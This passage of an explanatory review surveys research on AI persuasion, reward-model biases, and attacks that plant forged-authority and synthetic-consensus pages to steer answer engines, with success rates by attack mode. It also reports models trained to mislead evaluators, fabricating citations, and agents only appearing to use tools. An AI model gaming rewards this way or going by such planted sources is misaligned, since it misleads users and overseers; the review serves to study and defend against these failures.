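| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Choosing the best reply raised a small open model from about 6 points of opinion change to 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading model to persuade people. The last row suggests that the extra false claims were a by-product of producing so much detail, since deliberate fabrication didn't make replies more persuasive. Still, the researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options would produce 15.9 points of opinion change, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

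Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had paid time to prepare, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

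The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because speed, length and detail all changed at once, this test can't separate their effects. In a separate analysis of the conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

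Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and its advantage remained after adjusting for such language. "I am sure" did have an effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but those participants had little to judge by except a short explanation of an unfamiliar subject. The people in these conversations typically had 14 minutes of argument to consider.

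Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Across the averages for 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Factual detail may therefore act as a trust cue, with readers taking many specifics as a sign of a strong case. The researchers mention this possibility, but also that each claim may add a little persuasion of its own, or that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the reader.

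The conspiracy experiments suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain the AI's effect on belief. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened its effect. When Costello and colleagues told their model to stick to accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, although the average number of relevant claims per conversation only fell from 12.6 to 12.0. Those averages combine conversations for and against the theories, so the number may have fallen more in one group than in the other.

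The result also seems to contradict the finding that fabrication adds nothing. The two probably differ because both sides of a political question have true facts to use, while about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false and had little honest evidence behind them. The conspiracy experiments are therefore the better guide to factual answers. Someone who wants an answer engine to deny a real recall has few true facts to work with, and would probably benefit from inventing some.

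### Conversation, labels and exposure

Most of these experiments used conversations, whereas an answer engine often gives a single reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Argyle (2025) found that conversation had little advantage over a single generic message, and in *Just the Facts* one tailored message worked about as well as a dialogue. These results are hard to reconcile, but none of them is evidence that a single answer is harmless.

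Knowing that a machine wrote a text offers little protection against being persuaded by it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the label did not make messages less persuasive, or more so, although most participants believed the label. In conversation, knowing may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone chatted with an AI about matters such as the best time of day to exercise, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it.

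Large effects in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that no comparable influence has appeared outside studies. The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

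Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks to test persuasion in ordinary use. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the same, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

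The covert chatbot's small effect is reassuring about slow, hidden political influence, but less so about false answers to factual questions. The chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, so the effect may have been small because its arguments were weak or because people seldom encountered them. Someone who asks an answer engine about a heater has already raised the subject and probably has no firm view to defend. The experiment also compared whole conversations, so it can't show how much tone, layout or citations contributed.

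Changing someone's opinion is different from changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that conversations full of information, which change attitudes most, are less effective at producing political action.

### Displays meant to correct belief

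If people respond to stated confidence, accurate statements of it should help them. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with ratings they had already collected. They set two thresholds for the model's own confidence and matched the wording to it, with "not sure" below the lower threshold, "sure" above the upper one and "somewhat sure" in between. They then kept only the ratings where the participant had by chance seen the matching wording. Calibration error fell and discrimination improved for all three models, so the matched wording did more than lower trust equally for every answer.

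However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't know the right ones. The benefit might be larger outside an experiment, where people could look up the right answers. But nobody in the study used a system that consistently worded its answers this way, and the method depends on the model predicting its own errors reasonably well.

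Other displays have a mixed record. The coloured highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment lowered trust even when it marked statements as well supported. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. General warnings do little. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, such a description helps people decide which answers to check.

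False confidence indicators mislead people, at least a little. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned high- or low-confidence indicators to right and wrong answers about gardening, physics and medicine. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The random indicators therefore affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was correct. The two effects were roughly independent, so a wrong answer marked as high confidence would have looked about as accurate as a right one marked as low confidence.

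Both effects are small, and participants had no stake in the answers. After interviewing eight chatbot users, though, the researchers had reason to expect larger effects on some people. The users disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, and others as the share of the answer that is right. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A false indicator of high confidence would lead that user to skip the step most likely to expose the error.

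Once the researchers told participants which answers were correct, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, with larger falls when the chatbot had signalled high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should err towards caution. A company whose users discover its mistakes has good reason to follow that advice, but someone planting a false answer about a heater has much less reason to, because users who discover the error will mainly lose trust in the chatbot.

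## How training can reward the appearance of reliability

A company that loses users' trust when they discover errors has good reason to avoid false confidence, but its training process may still reward it. In preference training, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict raters' choices and scores each answer. The raters may be paid workers, ordinary users or another language model, and they often judge the finished answer without checking it. The reward model therefore learns what looks right to raters, and the main model learns to produce more answers that look right.

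### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose raters compare many answers about product recalls but seldom check them. They sometimes recognise a correct answer, so the reward model learns to add 1.0 point for correctness. It also learns to add 0.6 for a citation, 0.5 for firm wording and 0.4 for a tidy layout. These figures are made up, and a real reward model doesn't keep separate weights like this.

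| Answer about the heater | Points for correctness | Points for cues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and polished | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct and polished | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains that reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a gap in scores into a predicted preference. The analysis of Search Arena votes used the same formula, but here its only inputs are the two answers' scores. The polished wrong answer scores 0.5 points higher than the plain correct one, so the model predicts that raters will prefer it 62% of the time.

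A correct, polished answer still scores highest, but this reward gives far more weight to presentation than to accuracy. If the main model is right 80% of the time, adding all three cues to every answer raises its average score by 1.5 points, while raising its accuracy to 90% adds only 0.1. Cues also raise the score when the answer is a guess.

Small preferences can also grow during training. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies the spread of antithesis in research papers, points out that a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. In the idealised case where a feature adds a fixed amount d to the score of any answer, the best trade-off is:

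Odds of the feature after training = odds before training × e^(d ÷ β)

If raters prefer firm wording 55% of the time, other things being equal, d is about 0.2. Suppose 20% of answers were firm before training and β is 0.1. Training raises the odds of a firm answer from 0.25 to about 1.86, so 65% of answers end up firm, even though raters had only a slight preference for firm wording.

### What reward models prefer

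*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such preferences in real reward models. A language model rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. Four open reward models and three commercial models acting as graders then chose between the two versions. For each feature, people also judged 100 pairs, with three votes on each.

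The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. Some difference is unavoidable, since people are often split between two versions of the same answer, but these differences were also systematic. People's choices had a slight negative correlation with the added features (−0.12), while a strong reward model's had a positive one (+0.36). The reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The rate was lowest for lists, at around 15%, because people liked lists too.

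The reward models' training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the trained models favored jargon much more than people did. The formula above describes this kind of growth in a small preference, but here it happened inside the reward model, before the main model's training began. The comparison is only a correlation, so other features of the data may also have contributed.

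### Whether training misleads people

A biased reward model might only produce answers that people find annoying. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration that training could also make people worse at spotting errors. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

A pilot study for their programming experiment showed that students checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a small model for passing each problem's two easiest tests instead of the full set, which averaged 34 tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model wrote it before or after training. Training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The students'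 error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. After training, evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented after training was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

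As a control, the researchers trained the models again with a reward for correctness, which for programming tasks meant passing every test. The models became more accurate, and the rise in false approvals was much smaller. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method, caused most of the problem.

However, the reward may have been more flawed than the paper indicates. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, found that the paper's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the stories at all, so the trained model could learn only to sound right. When Fluri and his колleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose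 from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The same was true when they used the newer model but kept the cuts, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

The programming result is more reliable, but still open to doubt. The code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The reviewers did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations. The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is therefore evidence that a weak reward can have this effect, but a poor estimate of the effect's size in ordinary training.

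Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. This defence partly applies to answer engines, since a rater who never opens the sources is much like a reward model that never saw the story. But an answer engine can normally read the pages it cites, while Wen's model mostly couldn't read the passage it needed.

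Later work found similar effects without this setup. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared assistants before and after preference training. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) rose by 57.8%. Evaluators were more satisfied with the trained assistants. On two other benchmarks, the increases were all below 10%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

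The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a well-known case from a commercial product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied approvingly. The reviewers of Wen's paper accept that commercial systems have learned from users' feedback to mislead people, but they doubt that feedback from paid annotators has the same effect.

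### Are fake citations a product of reward?

Language models without search often invent references. The usual explanation is that they produce something plausible when they don't know a real one. Another explanation is that if nobody checks citations during training, an invented one earns as much reward as a real one. Naboulsi (2026) tested this second explanation in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

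The main analysis used twelve versions of open models from three families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, which had only been trained to predict text, and versions saved after three later stages of training. The first stage trained the model to imitate example answers, the second was preference training, and the third produced the released model. Every version answered 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. Some questions were about famous works, some were about obscure ones, and some had no real source.

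Naboulsi made four main predictions:

- Later training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably doesn't know it.
- Asking for citations would increase fabrication more in the later versions than in base models.
- A simple classifier could detect fabrication from the model's internal activity.
- A scoring model that saw only the surface features of citations would prefer the later versions' answers.

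The second prediction had the strongest support. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, and includes results from repeating the analysis with three more model versions.

| Models | Neutral question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve versions | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Later stages, original twelve versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base, all fifteen versions | 11.9% | 10.1% |
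| Later stages, all fifteen versions | 35.2% | 74.9% |

To check that the models weren't just writing more, Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The later versions fabricated citations in about 45% of these answers, about 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. Under the preregistered scoring method, the difference was 12.6 points. Naboulsi revised that method after a hand check showed that it had counted many fake citations as real.

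The low rates for base models don't mean they were careful. One of them gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its released version. The one base model added later behaved like a trained one, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations.

The first prediction failed. Fabrication about obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply for famous works. With twelve versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the usual significance threshold. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect became slightly negative. Training therefore seems to have made these models more prone to fabricate in general, with no extra increase for obscure works.

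The timing also fits poorly with the reward explanation, because most of the increase in the odds of fabrication came before any reward was involved. Compared with the base models, the odds were ten times higher after the imitation stage and seventeen times higher after preference training. Training on example answers may have given models the habit of citing without the knowledge to do it properly.

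The other two predictions held in part. A classifier trained on one group of citations separated real citations from fabricated ones in another group fairly well, scoring 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Naboulsi ran this test only on a compressed copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, although the registered plan called for a much larger one.

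The scoring model scored the released version's answer higher than the base model's 86% of the time. When Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all the pairs were ties. The score depended on the number of citations, and plausible authors or journal names added almost nothing to it. A reward of this kind would encourage more citations of any sort. Users in Search Arena similarly tended to vote for answers with more citations.

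Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Trained models may just follow instructions more closely, and a model that follows a request for sources without being able to look any up will invent some. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, but this study only compared finished models. An AI judge with web search assigned most of the labels, and about one in five of its fabrication verdicts was wrong, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact rates. None of the models tested could search, so the results provide little evidence about answer engines, which have real pages to cite.

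### Research agents that only appear to use their tools

A research agent can search repeatedly, open pages and query databases before it answers. Developers often train such agents by rewarding correctly formatted tool calls and correct final answers. An agent can earn both rewards while ignoring what the tools return, for example by running a search and then answering from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. The user sees a long record of searches, which makes the answer look carefully researched.

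One agent that the researchers trained in the usual way, with several tools available, sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool for reading pages. This alone doesn't prove that it ignored the results. But when the researchers replaced a tool's whole response with the single word "content", an agent trained with the usual rewards carried on as though it had found the information.

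Proof-of-Use requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, which documents it is relying on. The reward is then the plain average of three terms:

Reward = (valid citations + sensitivity to evidence + answer quality) ÷ 3

The reward term for valid citations is the average score of all steps after the first. A step scores +1 if its format is correct, the documents it cites exist and its verdict matches the citations, and −1 otherwise.

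To reward sensitivity to evidence, the researchers alter the results and measure how the agent's verdict changes. If the agent called the results helpful, they replace the cited documents with unrelated text, and the reward is the amount by which the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the results unhelpful, they insert a passage that appears relevant, and the reward is the amount by which that probability rises.

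Answer quality combines two scores from a language model, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. Support counts for more early in training, and the weight shifts towards correctness as the agent gets more answers right. If the overall format is invalid, the whole reward is −1.

On seven sets of questions, a language model rated the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct 4 to 11 percentage points more often than those of an agent with the same tools and the usual rewards. A language model also supplied part of the Proof-of-Use agent's reward, so the agent may have learned to produce answers that this kind of grader rates highly. Its lead was between 0.6 and 7.6 points when measured by word overlap with the reference answers, which doesn't involve a grader. Adding an irrelevant tool on a set of biomedical questions lowered the Proof-of-Use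 agent's score by 1.7 points and that of an agent with the usual rewards by 7.1.

These are mainly gains in accuracy. The sensitivity test measures whether the evidence affects the agent's judgment of how useful that evidence is. This is close to citation faithfulness but not the same, because the agent could still write its final answer from memory. But the method does address a gap, because the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, which were trained with rewards for correct answers, cited no more faithfully than the model they started from.

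Proof-of-Use could also make source poisoning easier. The passage inserted after an "unhelpful" verdict has to look relevant but need not be true. The agent earns reward for taking it seriously, so it learns to respond to whatever it retrieves. Ma and colleagues did not test it against pages written to deceive.

### Automated graders and public rankings

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, both to supply rewards and to compare finished products. In about 75% to 85% of cases, the three commercial graders in Bharadwaj's study chose the version of an answer that agreed with the user, while people chose it about half the time. The graders' preferences on length and vagueness also differed markedly from people's.

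Graders can also respond to authority. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled pairs of answers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them. Both models favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. They also favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old. Neither model mentioned these influences when explaining its choices, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the bias.

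Invented references could exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an answer that cites non-existent telecoms standards outscores a correct answer without citations. Naboulsi's results suggest that the number of references may matter more than how impressive they look, although those results come from a scoring model far simpler than a commercial grader.

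More capable graders don't necessarily solve the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) notes earlier evidence that models trained to reason at length still have such biases. Its method has graders answer specific factual questions, such as whether a source contains the claim, instead of giving a general rating, and uses human review to calibrate them. A grader that has to find the claim in the source is less able to reward polish.

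Public leaderboards that rely on votes have a similar weakness, because a model can climb the ranking by giving answers that only look better. Like Search Arena, Chatbot Arena collects votes between pairs of answers, and it ranks models by those votes. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are untrained and may spend only a minute on each comparison, yet companies use the ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models.

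The Bradley-Terry model used for Search Arena offers a possible correction, because it can estimate the effect of length or citation count separately and rank systems by their remaining strength. In the earlier example, a system that won 57% of votes only because it gave more citations would be level with its rival after this adjustment. But the adjustment works only for features that someone has measured, and a confident tone is harder to measure than length. If longer answers are more useful, it also removes some credit they deserve. And it changes only the ranking, so a system trained on the original votes still learns the voters' preferences.

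### Correcting the reward

It is better to fix the reward before training. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional examples in which the version with more jargon, padding or another unwanted feature lost. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the embellished version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on a standard benchmark. They still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the pairs, down from 39.4%.

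Corrections for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and padded versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older reward model scored the padded version higher, while some leading newer ones scored it lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

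*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that suppressing one cue pushes the model towards others, most likely confident wording and agreement with the user. The heater example shows why. If the developer removes the 0.4 points for layout, the wrong answer still earns 1.1 for its citation and firm wording, slightly more than the 1.0 for being correct. Replacing general ratings with a checklist can favour longer answers. In one set of checklists described in the paper, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those requirements.

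Developers therefore need to test for several cues at once, preferably on cases where the cue favours the worse answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one such test from pairs in which the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong. The paper also lists confidence and hedging as separate biases, since a reward model can favour either regardless of whether the answer is right.

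Another approach is to keep careless evaluators but tell the model which ones they are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how strict the evaluator is and uses a strict label when testing the model. The rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the model was evidently using them. But in three of the nine training runs, the model stayed sycophantic. A developer could discard those runs, but would need questions with known answers to identify them.

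## How attackers make web sources look authoritative and independent

Better rewards would not stop an answer engine from repeating a false page. Even a perfectly trained model could cite the heater seller's denial of the recall. The citation would pass the tests of support and faithfulness, because neither test covers who wrote the page or whether its claims are true.

An attacker therefore has to get a page to the model and make the model favour it over pages that disagree. When it weighs conflicting pages, the model is in much the same position as the readers in the earlier experiments. It has a lot of text about an unfamiliar product and little to go on except visible signs of credibility, such as an institution's name, a statistic or several pages that agree.

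### Writing pages for answer engines

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. The researchers measured how much of an answer drew on a given source and found that rewriting the source could raise this by up to 40%. Helpful changes included adding citations, quotations and statistics.

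*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and examined which side the models took. Relevance to the question mattered far more than style, and references or a confident tone had a neutral to negative effect. This differs from the previous result but doesn't contradict it, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model taking its side.

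Later work also suggests that content matters more than presentation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pairs of pages retrieved for the same question, one cited and one not. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the information the question called for. In 23.6%, the software could not read the page properly, and presentation caused only 5.4% of the failures. A language model classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it on 84 of 100 pairs. Repairs aimed at the diagnosed fault raised citation rates by a relative 15% to 40% while changing about 5% of the text. General rules such as "add statistics" sometimes made pages on niche subjects less likely to be cited.

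This favours people who make things up. An honest page may only touch on the question, whereas a fabricated one can answer it exactly.

Most GEO studies give the text directly to a model. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead published product pages for 80 fictional brands and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok to rank them. Each brand had six versions of one product, all with the same specifications. One version was the original, and each of the other five was rewritten with a different GEO method. The version rewritten with CORE, which repeatedly revises added text based on how a model ranks the page, came first for 66% to 76% of brands, depending on the engine, compared with 0% to 10% for the original.

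The live test is less realistic than it sounds. The researchers gave the engines the addresses of the six pages, so the engines didn't have to find them, and CORE had already used ChatGPT's rankings of these same products to improve the versions that lost. The results also depended heavily on the order of the links. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the order was random, but only 23.8% and 28.8% of the time in two fixed orders. Kong and colleagues defend random ordering because ChatGPT's result with it fell between its results for the two fixed orders, but Gemini's did not.

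CORE's advantage also disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions and reviews as plain text. The model usually ranked the CORE version last and put the original first more often than any other version. The study does not establish why, but Claude may treat heavily optimised text as a warning sign. If so, a page tuned for one engine could do badly on another.

### Where marketing becomes deception

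Some GEO helps customers as well as the company. If the heater's maker moves the model number and safety information to the top of its page, answer engines and customers both find them sooner.

One method that Kong and colleagues tested calls for compelling statistics and allows hypothetical ones, so it produced claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention" that nothing in the product's specifications supported. An automated check flagged all 80 of its descriptions, compared with one of CORE's. Even with invented numbers, this method came first for only 5% to 11% of brands on the three engines. CORE evidently didn't need false figures to win, although the check covered only numbers in the descriptions.

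All five methods also rewrote the customer reviews. This harms nobody when the customers are fictional, but a real shop that did it would be attributing words to its customers that they didn't write. A seller can deceive by inventing facts or by hiding who is speaking. Hiding the speaker can mislead even if every sentence is true, because praise from a stranger counts for more than praise from the seller.

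The term "GEO" now covers both sides of that line. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) uses it for coordinated efforts by commercial operators to plant fake content, such as invented reviews of invented brands. *EcoGEO* (2026) extends it from single pages to sets of pages, where an entry page and coordinated supporting pages together shape what an agent reads next and what it recommends. This method consists largely of making one party look like several.

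### Which sources models favour

Forging an authority is worthwhile only if models respond to authority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with facts that no model could already know. They took fictional people, buildings and companies and wrote pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They then asked 13 open models which value was right, with and without a named source above each table:

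Source preference = P(answer A, sources shown) − P(answer A, no sources shown)

A positive value means that the source attached to answer A helped it more than the other source helped answer B. The sources were also invented, so models could not rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper. All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers let models say that the question couldn't be answered, most still usually chose one of the two answers, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

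A label alone can make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions followed the wrong option 41.1% of the time when a false note attributed it to an expert and 12.5% of the time when the note attributed it to a majority.

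These are weak imitations of a web search. The note arrives alone, and the model has no other pages to compare it with.

### Forged authority and synthetic consensus

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the same signals in realistic search results. Its framework, SearchGEO, asked 13 models 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular target, usually an invented product or service. The models could search repeatedly, but a program intercepted their searches and returned stored Google results with the attacker's pages swapped in, so nothing false went online.

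The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the final answer recommended the target. A recommendation counted even if the model added a general warning such as "consult a professional". Another language model judged the answers. Without planted pages, no model recommended a target in any of 572 runs.

There were five attack modes, the first of which had two variants:

| Attack mode | What the attacker supplies | Average success |
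|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, as instructions | A normal page with commands to the model that visitors don't see | 0.3% |
| Hidden text, as evidence | The same page, hiding a false finding instead | 2.4% |
| Mismatched summary | A search summary that promotes the target, above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that appears to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
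| Authority plus citation chain | An apparent authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Attacks that used instructions or hidden text nearly always failed, while those that only presented false evidence often worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise suspicious instructions, which the pages offering false evidence don't contain.

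The percentages assume that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results. The first search for each question always returned ten results, with one planted page at the top for the first four rows of the table and three for the last two. Getting the first three places on Google may well be the hardest part of a real attack, so 37.2% is not a forecast of how often one would succeed. On the other hand, the attacker controlled no real government or university site and knew nothing about the model's instructions.

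Overall attack success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These averages include the hidden-text attacks, so they understate the danger from the methods an attacker would choose. Synthetic consensus, for example, succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 72.7% of cases. Success also varied by subject. Across all models, the citation chain worked in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but 18.2% of finance cases.

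In 15.0% of the citation-chain cases where the model did not recommend the target, its answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's position.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how credible each answer looked, without telling it about the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that recommended the target averaged 0.39 and the others 0.79. For consumer technology, they also had the model that wrote the answers rate them. It gave its own compromised answers 0.61, while the outside model gave them 0.30. A second model may therefore catch some problems that a self-check would miss, though human readers might not find the same answers suspicious.

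### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Synthetic consensus used three pages and forged authority only one, so comparing their average success rates can't separate the effect of agreement between pages from the effect of having more pages. Chen and colleagues separated the two in a further test on Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Adding copies of the same forged authority page left that attack's success rate roughly unchanged. The position of the planted pages in the results (top, middle or bottom) made no significant difference.

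This is how a sensible reader would treat evidence if the pages really were independent. In odds form, Bayes' rule says:

Odds after reading = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

For each page, r is how many times more likely the page is to recommend the product if the product is good than if it is bad. If the odds start even and each r is 3, a made-up value, three independent reviews raise the odds that the product is good to 27 to 1, or about 96%. One review raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%, and copies of that review add nothing because they would exist whether the product was good or bad. If the seller wrote all three pages and would have praised the product regardless, each r is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%.

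The model can't tell who actually wrote each page, so it has to infer independence from differences in site name, listed author, wording and type of page, which one person can easily vary. A citation chain has the same flaw, since a review and a forum post that both cite one authority add no independent support for its claims.

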